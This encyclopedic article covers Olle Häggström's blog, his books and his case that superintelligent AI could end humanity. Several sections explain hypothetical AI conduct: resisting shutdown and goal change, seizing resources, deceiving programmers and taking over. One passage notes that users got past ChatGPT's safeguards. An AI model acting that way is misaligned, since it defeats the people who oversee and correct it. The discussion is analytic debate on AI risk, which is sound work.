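# Häggström hävdar: Olle Häggström's blog on AI and existential risk

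## The blog, its author and his books

*Häggström hävdar* ("Häggström claims") is a blog in Swedish and English by Olle Häggström, professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. He has written it since 2011, on subjects including religion, climate change, biographies and Swedish public debate. Readers abroad know it mostly for his argument that artificial intelligence (AI) much more capable than people could wipe out humanity, and that the companies trying to build it are moving recklessly fast. Häggström has made the same argument in books, research papers and, since November 2025, a second blog called *Crunch Time for Humanity*.

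A few terms come up often in these writings. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's future. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability in nearly every cognitive task. Alignment means giving an AI goals compatible with human values and survival. Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a given level, such as AGI.

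Häggström has grown wary of the term AGI. In a talk in Lund, *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga* ("AI is humanity's most fateful question"), Häggström (2025) admitted that he had helped overuse it. Because the definition covers everything people can do, people are tempted to write off an AI as soon as it fails at some easy task. He is concerned with when AI becomes sufficiently better than people at the skills that count in a struggle for power. He is confident that tying a shoelace is not one of those skills, but thinks language and software development may be.

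### A probabilist changes subject

Häggström, born in 1967, took his doctorate at Chalmers in 1994 and worked for many years on percolation theory. A percolation model is a network whose links are open or blocked at random, like the channels in a porous stone, and mathematicians study whether water can get through. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences elected him a member in 2004. According to *Olle Häggström*, Chalmers' page about him, most of his research qualifications are still in probability theory, but he has turned much of his attention to existential risk and AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI from escaping human control.

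The publication list on that page shows the change, with papers on percolation and random walks far down and "Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations" and "Chess as a testing grounds for the oracle approach to AI safety" near the top. The list also includes a good deal of polemic in Swedish against anti-Darwinist uses of mathematics, a candidate for university head whom he considered hostile to science, and what he called climate hooliganism. He was starting public arguments over bad reasoning well before AI became his main subject.

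Häggström writes on his Substack profile that proving theorems had been fun but was "no longer enough to motivate me", and he went looking for the most crucial issues facing humanity. He calls himself there a "concerned world citizen and professor of mathematical statistics (in that order)". The Norwegian newspaper *Morgenbladet* ran a six-page profile of him in November 2026, and Häggström (2026), in *Porträtterad i Morgenbladet*, reprinted its opening. Its writers placed him in an academic subculture of technologists, transhumanists, radical philosophers and effective altruists (people who try to work out by evidence and calculation how to do the most good). They wrote that this subculture was long obscure but that its ideas now dominate the conversation about AI.

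### One blog in two languages

The motto under the blog's title describes its contents as a citizen and mathematician's views on society, literature and science. Häggström (2016) admitted in *Reaktioner på Here Be Dragons* that a review by the computer scientist Devdatt Dubhashi nearly made him blush. In it, Dubhashi called the blog "hyperactive" and some of its polemics bad-tempered, and said their subjects moved from religion and rationality in the early years to climate change and then AI.

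Häggström had begun turning to AI by the spring of 2013. In September 2014 Häggström (2014) collected links to twenty posts on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and related topics, the oldest from March 2013. Nine were in Swedish and eleven in English. In the same post he announced a new tag, "in English", and counted sixteen posts that qualified for it. AI therefore seems to have been his main reason for writing in English. One of the eleven was a guest post by the mathematician David Sumpter, who called the intelligence explosion nonsense. In an intelligence explosion, AI builds better AI, which builds better AI in turn, leading rapidly to superintelligence. Häggström answered Sumpter the next day.

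The readerships of the blog's Swedish and English posts overlapped. Swedes argued in Swedish in the comments under Häggström's English post *Superintelligence review* (2014), and he replied there. When one reader asked whether it might make sense to build as many different superintelligent AIs as possible from the start, Häggström answered that it sounded horribly dangerous.

More recent posts divide the two languages in the same way. In an English post in August, Häggström (2025) discussed Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The book bored him because Altman remained a distant figure throughout and it contained little about his view of extinction risk. On Nobel Day in December 2024, Häggström wrote a Swedish post pointing readers to his article in the magazine *Kvartal* about two of that year's laureates, Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, who had both signed a 2023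 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Many of his Swedish posts on AI similarly announce and excerpt what he has published in the Swedish press.

### *Here Be Dragons*

Häggström's blog and his other writing draw on each other. He first published his review of Bostrom's book in the Swedish magazine *Axess*, then translated it for the blog and wrote five more posts on points the magazine had no room for. Dubhashi saw the blog's years of argument as leading up to Häggström's book *Here Be Dragons: Science, Technology and the Future of Humanity*, which Oxford University Press published in January 2016. The probabilist David Aldous likened the book's style to "a kind of erudite blog" in a five-star customer review on Amazon.

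One of the ten chapters in Häggström's *Here be dragons* (2016), "Computer revolution", deals with machines. Others take up the climate, the engineering of "better humans", nanotechnology, the nature of science, the colonisation of space, and the question of what people should want. In the book's abstract, Häggström compared the prevailing attitude to new technology to "running blindfold and at full speed into a minefield". The philosopher Lars Bergström (2016), discussing the book in Swedish, listed some of the dangers it covers, including nuclear war, engineered pathogens, cheap weapons made with nanotechnology, and physics experiments that might create a black hole. He also counted more than five hundred works in the bibliography.

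At that stage, AI was one of several dangers Häggström discussed. Another was a proposal to counter global warming by pumping sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. He points out that the pumping could never stop, because if a later generation became unable to continue, the suppressed warming would arrive at once. He also worries that drugs or implants that improve thinking could lead to an arms race in which nobody dares to abstain. In both cases, a technology that looks helpful on its own becomes dangerous because of how people and states would have to behave once it was in use.

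The early reviews were mostly warm. Jonathon Keats called the book "an essential provocation" in *New Scientist*, and Stephen Cave stressed in the *Financial Times* that Häggström does not claim to know how things will turn out. Häggström, who gathered these reactions on the blog, noted that he had known none of the newspaper and magazine reviewers beforehand, but that the bloggers were all friends or acquaintances, which might have influenced their judgement. One of the bloggers, the economist Robin Hanson, nevertheless objected to how the book presented his analyses of a future in which copying a person is as cheap as copying a music file, and Häggström conceded that the complaint was partly justified. Anders Sandberg, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, praised the book as a map that favours scope over detail, and disclosed that it discusses several of his papers.

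The longest criticism came from a sceptics' site, Debunking Denialism, whose *Harbingers of Doom* (2017) concluded a ten-part review begun the previous March. The reviewer reported factual errors in history, chemistry, biology and philosophy, mostly in areas far from Häggström's own, and found him "far too credulous" towards the futurists he admires. But the reviewer thought the climate chapter excellent, and praised Häggström for dismantling the Doomsday argument, an attempt to predict the end of humanity from a few pieces of data, and for admitting that Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power, is a form of curve-fitting. It is plausible that a statistician writing about ten fields would be strongest on questions about what data can support.

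Häggström later wrote in *Announcing "Crunch Time for Humanity"* that parts of the book have aged reasonably well but that the AI chapter is "very much out of date". He referred readers instead to *Our AI future and the need to stop the bear*, which he wrote in February 2025.

### *Tänkande maskiner*

Häggström's next book, *Tänkande maskiner: Den artificiella intelligensens genombrott* ("Thinking Machines: The Breakthrough of Artificial Intelligence"), was about AI alone. The Stockholm publisher Fri Tanke released it in the spring of 2021. Häggström soon cited it on the blog, in a post with a reference list like a research paper's. Two years later so much had happened that he wrote a long afterword, which the publisher also put online for free as *Händelseutvecklingen 2021–2023* (2023) ("Developments 2021–2023").

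In it he dates a new era in AI from 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public. He describes ChatGPT as a more convenient way to use an existing language model, because people could ask it a question instead of beginning a text and hoping the model would complete it well. He considers GPT-4, which followed in March 2023, the larger technical step. One of his examples, taken from researchers at Microsoft, is GPT-4's proof in rhyming verse that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Having to rhyme keeps the model from reproducing one of the many textbook versions of the proof and forces it to put the reasoning into its own words.

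The afterword also corrects the first edition. In 2021 Häggström still relied on the old assumption that machines would take over manual work first and intellectual or artistic work much later. By 2023 he thought plumbers and carpenters were probably safer from automation than lawyers and copywriters. More importantly, he now found it considerably more plausible that the dominant method, training very large neural networks with ever more data and computing power, could lead all the way to an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the consequences could be almost limitlessly good or could mean the annihilation of humanity. The race between companies worried him because it pressures them to neglect safety.

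In August 2025 Häggström wrote on his blog that his "latest book" contained his longest argument that the leading AI companies are likely to have a stupendous influence on the whole future of humanity. He did not name the book, but he probably meant the edition of *Tänkande maskiner* with the new afterword, since it is his most recent known book and contains that argument.

### From 2200 to "months rather than years"

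When Häggström reviewed Bostrom in 2014, he took the danger seriously but wrote that it was hard even to say whether 2030 or 2200 was the more realistic prediction for the great breakthrough. He later recalled that the crucial transition had seemed most likely at least decades away, which made the whole issue "somewhat abstract". His timelines began to shrink from about 2019, the year of GPT-2. He remembers this early language model's ability to pick up the genre of a text as a revelation, though he does not name it as the cause of the change. In early 2023 he came into contact with Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and by his own account finally realised that he had to take timelines "measured in years, not decades" seriously.

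The shift looks more gradual in what he published at the time. He was still working on the afterword to *Tänkande maskiner* in September 2023, months after encountering Kokotajlo's ideas. The main estimate it gave Swedish readers that year was that sweeping change was one or two decades away, with "perhaps even faster" in a parenthesis. This is not a contradiction, since he could take a possibility seriously without expecting it.

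By January 2025 Häggström's emphasis had shifted, and he argued on the blog that timelines are very hard to predict but that it is a mistake to infer from this that they are long. That April, Häggström (2025) recommended *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario by Kokotajlo and four others. For the previous ten months, his reference for such scenarios had been Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. In the Lund talk a few weeks later, he explained the kind of data behind the forecast. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, had measured software tasks by how long they take a human expert. The longest tasks AI could manage had grown from a few seconds in 2019 to about an hour in 2025, doubling every seven months on average. At that rate, they would reach about 11 hours after two more years and 35 after three. Häggström granted that such curve-fitting is highly uncertain,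 and added that progress since 2024 seemed, if anything, faster than the trend.

In November 2026 he shortened his timelines again in *Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026), reacting to a METR report on how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic, where the share of work done by AI had changed drastically within twelve months. Six days later, *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) added an interview with the safety researcher Paul Christiano and repeated that transformative events might come "within months rather than years". At each step Häggström was responding to other people's forecasts and measurements, so his estimates are about as reliable as his choice of whom to trust, and they add little evidence independent of Kokotajlo or METR.

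Shorter timelines also changed what Häggström worries about. In a discussion on the rationalist forum LessWrong, he wrote that his concern used to have a utopian side, about what humanity might become after a successful transition. He now thinks mainly about whether he, his family and the other eight billion people alive will survive into the 2030s and 2040s.

### *Crunch Time for Humanity*

Häggström started the second blog because of this urgency. He reasoned that getting AI right takes global coordination, that coordination takes public awareness, and that a mostly Swedish blog reaches few of the people concerned. In *Crunch Time for Humanity*, a post on the old blog dated 11 November 2025, Häggström (2025) wrote that he had launched the new blog the week before (3–9 November). The new blog would be in English only and cover only AI risk and AI safety. He assured readers that he was not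 giving up *Häggström hävdar*, but said it might shift somewhat towards subjects other than AI and matters of interest mainly to Swedes.

He has kept the first half of that plan. Between 2 April and 7 July 2026, Häggström (2026) published twelve posts about AI on *Crunch Time for Humanity*. Their subjects include Pope Leo XIV's concern about the technology, Richard Dawkins's views on whether a chatbot could be conscious, the future of mathematics, and Europe's position among the world powers. The posts of 11 and 17 November on his timelines also appeared there.

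The old blog still covers AI. Its posts of 7 and 12 November 2026 are both about AI and both in Swedish, so the two blogs now differ more in language than in subject. The second post, Häggström's *Tre svar på frågan om matematiker är mer benägna än andra* (2026), concerns a survey in which the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked some fifty researchers how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction, or a comparably permanent loss of control over the future, before 2050. The three highest answers all came from mathematicians at Chalmers, namely Häggström, Torbjörn Lundh and Johan Wästlund. The reporter asked them why but had room for only fragments of their replies, so Häggström published the three letters on the blog. Wästlund credited a mathematical way of thinking, but allowed that the colleagues might have influenced one another, even if they seldom meet in the coffee room.

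## Why he thinks superintelligent AI could end humanity

Häggström took most of his case for the danger from Nick Bostrom and set it out on the blog in his September 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The review is continuous prose, but its reasoning can be laid out as five premises.

1. People can eventually build an AI whose general intelligence exceeds their own.
2. Such an AI is also better than people at building AI, which starts an intelligence explosion.
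3. A superintelligence can have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
4. Almost whatever the final goal is, the same intermediate aims serve it: staying switched on, becoming more intelligent, copying its code to other machines, acquiring hardware and other resources, and keeping the final goal as it is. Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis.
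5. People must therefore give the AI the right goal before it becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it will not let them change it.

Bostrom's example is a machine built to make paperclips by people who mean no harm. If it becomes the seed of an intelligence explosion, it can make more paperclips by acquiring more metal and machinery and by preventing people from switching it off. It ends up turning the whole solar system, people included, into paperclips. A kinder goal may not help. Häggström mentions that an AI with the goal of making people happy might rewire their brains so that they are happy whatever happens to them. Bostrom calls the task of supplying the right goal in time the control problem. In the first of his follow-up posts, Häggström asked what to do if human values are fundamentally incoherent, which would make it unclear what the right goal is.

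One reader of the review could not see how a metal box that produces only computer files could threaten anybody, since somebody would still have to mine the iron and run the steelworks. Häggström answered that a superintelligence would not need humanoid robots, and referred the reader to a scenario by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which an AI gets its first physical tools by mail order.

### The exchange with David Sumpter

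Häggström had defended the idea of an intelligence explosion on the blog a year before the review. Readers often complained that he gave futurist scenarios too much credit, so he invited David Sumpter, professor of applied mathematics at Uppsala University, to make the sceptical case. In *Why "intelligence explosion" and many other futurist arguments are nonsense* (2013), Sumpter imagines a Mesopotamian who sees a wheeled chariot for the first time, 5,000 years ago, and foresees chariots without horses, tracks across the planet, flying chariots, and bombs that wipe out cities. The neighbours call this nonsense and go back to the harvest, and Sumpter thinks they were right to, even though the predictions came true.

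Sumpter's reason comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence. M1 is a model of the future with flying bombers, and M2 is a modest one in which somebody builds a four-wheeled wagon. Seeing one chariot pass is decent evidence for M2 but almost none for M1, so P(M2 | Data) is far larger than P(M1 | Data). M1 also contains many unknown quantities, and averaging over all the values they might take leaves it with very little support. Sumpter called models with so little support nonsense, and he counted the intelligence explosion among them. He wrote that scientists do better to ask whether a person-sized robot can walk for two minutes in a light wind.

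In *No nonsense* (2013), Häggström replied that he was agnostic about whether an intelligence explosion was likely and wanted only to show that Sumpter's argument failed. He took Sumpter to be claiming that the subject was unscientific and that an intelligence explosion was very improbable.

Häggström answered the charge that studying the intelligence explosion was unscientific by comparing it to climate research. Nobody can test a hypothesis about the distant future today, but climate scientists deduce such hypotheses from things they can test, such as the greenhouse effect and the carbon cycle. People who study the intelligence explosion also have data to reason from, including the growth of computing power and the fact that the laws of nature have produced intelligent life at least once. He granted that climate science has an incomparably firmer basis.

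Häggström used a counterexample to argue that a much harder task need not be much less probable. He had finished all 16 of the Gothenburg half marathons he had started. Running the full 21,097.5 metres is many times more difficult than running the first 500, yet he put his chances at about 0.97 for the race and 0.995 for the first 500 metres. The difference depends on how likely he is to finish once he has run the first 500 metres, and that probability is 0.97/0.995, or about 0.975. A commenter, Anders M., thought the example weak because a half marathon is just the same 500 metres repeated some 42 times. He suggested rockets as a better example. In 1919 a sceptic could have pointed out that Robert Goddard struggled to make a rocket fly straight for ten metres, and concluded that nobody would reach the moon.

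Sumpter answered in the comments that he had never meant to call an intelligence explosion very unlikely. He meant that there was no model built on data for estimating its probability. He said such a model exists for a runner and has been tested on that runner and many others. He did not know whether to base a model of an intelligence explosion on bioengineering, Moore's law or programs that play *Jeopardy!*. Every candidate model had many quantities he could not estimate, and some predicted an explosion while others did not.

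Häggström welcomed this as a retreat. He asked Sumpter to remember, if he ever had research money to distribute, that climate research got at least a thousand times as much as research on the intelligence explosion. Sumpter then wrote that the subject was still nonsense and, at present, unscientific. He said that if its theorists were his doctoral students, he would tell them to get their data right before building on it, and gave the example of Charles Darwin, who sailed round the world for five years before he sketched a tree of life.

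By the end of the thread, Sumpter had given up any claim that the probability was low, and Häggström had admitted that the research was "still very poor" beside established sciences and that no data conclusively showed an intelligence explosion to be possible or likely. They still disagreed about how much deduction from thin data is acceptable in science, with Häggström accepting more than Sumpter because the future of humanity may be at stake. A commenter called AlphaCeph explained the disagreement better than either of them had. AlphaCeph argued that scientists have good reason to distrust grand theorising, since with most technologies they lose nothing by waiting for the details, but that with AI smarter than people, waiting might mean working out how to control it only after it exists. Häggström agreed with this explanation.

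Sumpter's final position also fits poorly with his own Bayesian method. Someone with many plausible models, only some of which predict an explosion, should average over them. This gives a very uncertain probability, not the negligible one that the word "nonsense" suggests.

### Physical limits and Moore's law

Another commenter, Emil, objected to the argument from growth in computing power. He pointed out that world population and life expectancy have also risen steeply, but nobody expects them to rise forever, because food runs out and people get cancer. He saw no reason why computing should escape such limits. Häggström replied that all serious thinkers on the subject accept that exponential growth must flatten out, and that the word "Singularity" is only a manner of speaking. Emil then asked why the ceiling should lie above superintelligence and not below it. Häggström answered that this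 was an open problem, and that Emil was wrong to be so sure of the solution. He had come to think that introducing the idea with a simple calculation from Moore's law was a teaching mistake, because intelligent newcomers find the holes in the calculation and think they have refuted the whole idea.

A reviewer signing as emilskeptic, probably the same Emil, repeated the objection in a review of *Here Be Dragons* at Debunking Denialism. He added that Moore's law is partly a self-fulfilling prophecy because chip companies have used it as a business target. He also accused Häggström of contradicting himself by calling the law no more than "nice pieces of curve-fitting" on one page and listing it among the empirical data on another. These descriptions don't really contradict each other, since a fitted curve is evidence about past growth even if it guarantees nothing about the future.

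The reviewer had a stronger point about the first premise. Häggström had called it "anthropo-hubristic and insane" to think that human intelligence is the highest possible. The reviewer agreed, but said this does not show that computers can become much more intelligent than humans. Häggström's 2013 reply to Emil is consistent with that objection, because he had claimed only that the question was open. That is enough to justify research and concern, but it does not establish the premise.

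### Common sense

Häggström argues that AI's stupid mistakes do not show that powerful AI is far away. His favourite example is an AI that was supposed to keep a television camera on the ball during a football match but kept following a linesman's bald head. Critics, including Steven Pinker, whom he cites, conclude from such failures that AI lacks common sense and will not threaten anybody soon. Häggström (2021) gave two reasons against this inference in *Artificial general intelligence and the common sense argument*, a July blog post that he turned into a book chapter of the same title (2022).

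His first reason is that the argument is circular. "Common sense" tends to mean whatever people still do better than AI, and AGI, by definition, matches people at everything. So critics can find failures of common sense until AGI arrives, whether that is in five years or five hundred. The existence of these failures is therefore no evidence of how far off AGI is, though the rate at which they disappear might be.

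He also doubted that an AI must have common sense before it becomes dangerous. Citing the football match to belittle AI is no more convincing than citing chess to belittle people. Häggström was already asking which abilities matter in a struggle for power, as he would in Lund in 2025. His example was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a maze to marked squares. Human players soon notice that a box pushed into a corner is stuck there for good. An AI system had solved Sokoban puzzles at a superhuman level, apparently without ever learning this. Häggström knew of no clear argument why the same could not happen with a task as large as taking over the world. Sokoban is evidence that skill without common sense is possible, but its fixed rules and tiny world mean it gives little idea of how far such skill extends.

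He thought language mattered more than board games, since people control the world largely by what they say and write. The language model GPT-3 had improved on GPT-2 through size alone, and nobody knew how much more could be gained this way. He suggested that making models bigger might be the crucial ingredient for AGI. Others drew the opposite conclusion that year. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), denied that GPT-3 was a first step towards AGI, because it lacked common-sense knowledge. The computer scientist Erik Larson, in a book reviewed in The Next Web's *Common sense is a huge blind spot for AI developers* (2021), called it a myth that ever bigger neural networks would lead to AGI.

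Later developments have supported Häggström's guess about language. The AI systems that completed increasingly long software tasks in METR's measurements are language models. Their progress does not show whether size alone was enough, because developers had also added new training methods by then.

### AI that builds better AI

Häggström also changed the self-improvement premise in the common sense post. In 2014 he assumed AI would surpass people in general intelligence before it began improving itself. In 2021 he required only that AI become good enough at building AI, a condition that is easier to test.

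He had told Sumpter that a key part of the problem was what Yudkowsky calls the return on cognitive investment. In a simple version, each improvement in an AI makes possible another one k times as large. If the first improvement has size 1, the total is 1 + k + k² + k³ and so on. If k is below 1, the total levels off at 1/(1 − k), which is 2 when k = 0.5. If k stays above 1, each improvement is larger than the last, and growth continues until something else, such as a shortage of chips, stops it.

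The METR report on Anthropic that led Häggström to shorten his timelines in November 2026 gives this premise some support, because AI was speeding up the company's research. But AI could do this by taking over much of the routine work while people still supplied most of the new ideas. That would not close the loop the premise describes, and AI's share of the work does not measure k.

### Could a superintelligence keep a bad goal?

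Häggström calls the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses together Omohundro-Bostrom theory, after Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. He relies on the theory, but in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) he examined four lines of criticism against it. He judged them "far from conclusive", but serious enough to call for caution about any prediction drawn from the theory.

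One difficulty is that a goal can refer to the AI itself. Bostrom had already noticed that a superintelligence with the final goal of being stupid could not keep both the goal and the intelligence for long. The physicist Max Tegmark raised another difficulty, which is that a goal can rest on a false picture of the world. If an AI aims to get as many souls as possible into heaven and then learns that there is no heaven, it is unclear what it would do.

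The third difficulty is human motivation. Few people could name their final goal, and many change their aims in life, as the reviewer at Debunking Denialism objected. The reviewer asked why an AI should be unable to question its goals if people are intelligent enough to question theirs.

Häggström gave his fullest answer in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers switching to the goal of preserving ecosystems. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and since it has not switched yet, that standard is still the number of paperclips. The old goal nearly always scores better by that standard. Häggström suggested that people are more flexible because they are confused about what they want, not because they are more intelligent. The nearest human equivalent he gives to the paperclip maximiser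 is a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose. This explains how an AI with one clear goal could be both brilliant and rigid, but it does not show that the AI people build will have one clear goal.

He was replying to the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who thought that the word "intelligence" had two senses in the argument for existential risk. They argued that an AI needs general intelligence to escape human control, and that general intelligence covers every cognitive ability, including ethical reasoning. In their view, the orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching whatever goal one has. They concluded that an AI with general intelligence would see that killing everyone for the sake of paperclips is wrong.

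Häggström answered that an AI can understand a thought without accepting it. A more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. For an AI that cares only about winning at the board game Go, it is equally false that killing all humans has negative utility if the number of games won stays the same. If we instead define "negative utility" independently of the AI's goal, for instance by counting violations of the Ten Commandments, the AI may agree that killing everyone violates them and do it anyway because it does not care about the commandments.

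That leaves moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. Häggström pointed out that such truths would not save anyone unless a sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them and discovering them compelled it to act on them. He called this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He doubts that it holds, but conceded that most of his reasoning fails if it does. He also conceded that his defence was partly circular, because he had assumed that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what he was trying to show.

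Even an AI compelled to be moral might wipe out humanity. If the morally right thing is to maximize pleasure, human brains are an inefficient use of matter, and a moral superintelligence would have reason to turn them into something that feels more pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom proposed a compromise that people could adopt if they can still choose the AI's values. The AI would leave the Milky Way to humans and animals and use a hundred billion other galaxies to maximize pleasure.

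### Goals that change under pressure

Häggström described one case in which even a devoted paperclip maximiser would give up its goal. A stronger AI captures the maximiser and offers it a deal. If the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips as big as Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. If it refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. The maximiser accepts and rewrites its own goal because doing so will result in more paperclips.

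He had already worked out a general version of this with the economist James Miller and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In their 2020 paper, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, they divided the orthogonality thesis in two. The strong thesis is that in any given environment, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The weak thesis is only that for almost any such pair, there is some environment in which the two are compatible. They rejected the strong thesis and kept the weak one.

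Their argument uses game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. An AI may promise Alice a reward for helping it, but once she has helped, giving her the reward is a pure loss. Alice foresees this and refuses. If the AI can visibly change its goals so that it hates breaking promises, Alice helps and the AI ends up better off, even judged by its original goals. Merely acting as if its goals had changed would not bring the same benefit, because Alice responds to the goals themselves. This works only if the AI cares how others will treat it and they can see at least part of its goals. A more intelligent AI will usually understand such situations better, so its final goal depends on its intelligence.

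The paper describes an extreme case of this in which many equally advanced AIs compete and the slightest disadvantage is fatal. Each gives up a little more of its original goal to be a better ally or a more frightening enemy. In the end the survivors may all have nearly the same goal, shaped almost entirely by the need to survive.

Häggström (2020) presented the result on the blog in *New AI paper with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy*, with an abstract that ends by denying that the result weakens the arguments about risk. That seems right for an AI far stronger than everyone around it, which has nobody to bargain with and no reason to change. The result is less one-sided for weaker AIs. In the story that opens the paper, a paperclip maximiser adopts human welfare as part of its goal because its programmers can still switch it off, though according to the paper, deceiving them would have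 served it better. The competitive case suggests another worry about the fifth premise. If competition can weaken an AI's commitment to making paperclips, it can presumably weaken its concern for people too, so giving an AI the right goal at the start might not be enough.

Instrumental convergence also has critics. Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will tend to seek power, but the philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems face five challenges. Häggström's case does not depend on those theorems. Without a sound proof, however, the fourth premise rests on informal reasoning about what would be useful to almost any agent.

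In his reply to Müller and Cannon, Häggström treated this uncertainty as a matter of probability. The chance that the Moral Realism Tall Order is true lowers the risk of catastrophe but does not bring it to zero, so superintelligent AI still poses an existential risk. That conclusion is weak on its own, since almost anything has a nonzero probability. Häggström saw this problem and added in a footnote that he did not mean a tiny chance of an enormous loss. In 2021 he put the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at roughly 10%, the figure the philosopher Toby Ord had given the year before, and referred readers to *Tänkande maskiner* for his reasons.

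## His replies to people who dismiss the risk or want faster AI

In 2021 Häggström put the risk at roughly 10%, which is compatible with expecting AI to turn out well. His disagreement is with people who think the danger deserves no attention or that talking about it does harm.

### Steven Pinker

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the story of the paperclip machine assumes that its builders are foolish. He grants that a machine designed to make paperclips, with no regard for people's wish not to become paperclips, "might wreak havoc", but says this is why nobody would ever give a machine that single goal. When he and Häggström sat on the same panel in Brussels in October 2017, Pinker's remedy was "don't build such stupid systems!"

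Pinker had made another objection in 2014, in a comment on the website Edge. He wrote that stories of AI catastrophe "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". In his view, the urge to dominate is a human trait, and a machine could be brilliant without it. Häggström can accept this, since the orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals. He answers that, because of instrumental convergence, even a machine without this urge would have reason to gather resources and keep people from switching it off, whatever its goal. Häggström says he had explained this theory in Brussels minutes before Pinker made an objection that it already answered.

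Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now* came out a few months later. In a post on 28 January 2019, titled *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk*, Häggström called its chapter on existential threats "jam-packed with bad scholarship". He wrote the post mainly to send readers to an essay in *Salon* by his friend and co-author Émile Torres, who then published as Phil Torres. Häggström loved two of Pinker's earlier books, and said he used to consider Pinker an honest and trustworthy scholar.

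The clearest example of bad scholarship concerns Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher. In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker lists Russell among the experts who publicly doubt that advanced AI threatens an existential catastrophe. Torres objected that Russell takes the threat very seriously. Within two days, Pinker replied on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog that Torres "misunderstands the nature of quotation". In Häggström's summary of this defence, Pinker needed words to illustrate his own ideas, so it did not matter what their original authors had meant. Pinker also stood by his claim about Russell, quoting him as saying that "there are reasons for optimism".

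Häggström replied on 30 January. The phrase comes from Russell's eight-paragraph answer to a 2015 question from Edge, where it introduces a list of things people could do to avert the danger. Häggström suspected that Pinker imagined every researcher on existential risk as someone proclaiming "we're doomed", and so mistook anyone with a constructive suggestion for a sceptic. Häggström is right that Russell isn't a sceptic, since someone who proposes ways to avoid a catastrophe evidently thinks one is possible. Pinker's defence might excuse borrowing a well-turned phrase, but it doesn't excuse including Russell in a list of sceptical experts, because readers would take the list as evidence of what he believes.

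None of this settles whether Pinker is wrong about engineering, a question Häggström's post covered in much less depth. He wrote that the literature shows alignment to be "filled with subtle obstacles and traps" and named works by Yudkowsky, Bostrom and himself, but he gave no example of an obstacle or trap. He added that Pinker had a "plateau-shaped learning curve" and would probably ignore the references or search them for misleading quotes.

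A better reply is that Pinker assumes builders choose a machine's goal and can see in advance whether it is stupid. The developers of today's leading models train them by rewarding some kinds of behaviour, rather than writing in a goal, and then test the result, which can differ from what they wanted. Häggström recalls in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that ChatGPT had safeguards against explaining how to cook methamphetamine, and that users found ways round them within two weeks of its release. "Don't build such systems" is therefore harder advice to follow than Pinker supposed. But a chatbot that gives out a forbidden recipe is far from seizing power, and it does so because a person has tricked it, not because it has a dangerous goal of its own.

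### Mathias Sundin's case for speed

Mathias Sundin, a former Liberal member of the Swedish parliament, chairs the Warp Institute foundation and co-founded the optimistic news site Warp News. He and Häggström first clashed over a March 2023 open letter, which Häggström had signed, that asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful models for six months. FUF's *Week 15* (2023), a review of Swedish opinion pages, summarises their exchange in the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that April.

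Sundin argued that a pause has costs that are easy to overlook because nobody misses a breakthrough that never happened. He also argued that the democracies were ahead, and that stopping would let China, Russia and other malicious actors catch up or take the lead. He still wanted the right actors to use AI in the right way. The headline of his article called the threat of an AI apocalypse pure fantasy. The subtitle of his later Quillette article, *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition* (2024), makes the milder claim that something terrible need not happen just because we can imagine it. That is true, but it does not answer Häggström's case, which rests on reasons why a very capable AI would resist control.

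Häggström replied in *Aftonbladet* that avoiding disaster would take agreements to slow down. He also pointed out that Sundin took it for granted that Chinese companies would be less willing than American ones to act responsibly and cooperate. Sundin needed to defend that assumption, but Häggström's objection doesn't show that Chinese companies would cooperate, and a pause without them would still carry the risk that Sundin described.

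Sundin has since turned to how people can benefit from AI. In *The Fifth Acceleration*, an AIAW Podcast interview with the same title as a book he was about to publish, he discussed why Sweden was falling behind in using AI and proposed giving every citizen free access to it.

### "Certain doom"

In *Quillette*, Sundin portrayed the physicist Max Tegmark as a prophet of doom. He quoted Tegmark's August 2023 talk on Swedish public radio, in which Tegmark said he believed the AI we are trying to build "will probably annihilate all of humanity pretty soon". Sundin commented that there were "no ifs or buts" and no talk of a 10 percent risk, "just the promise of certain doom".

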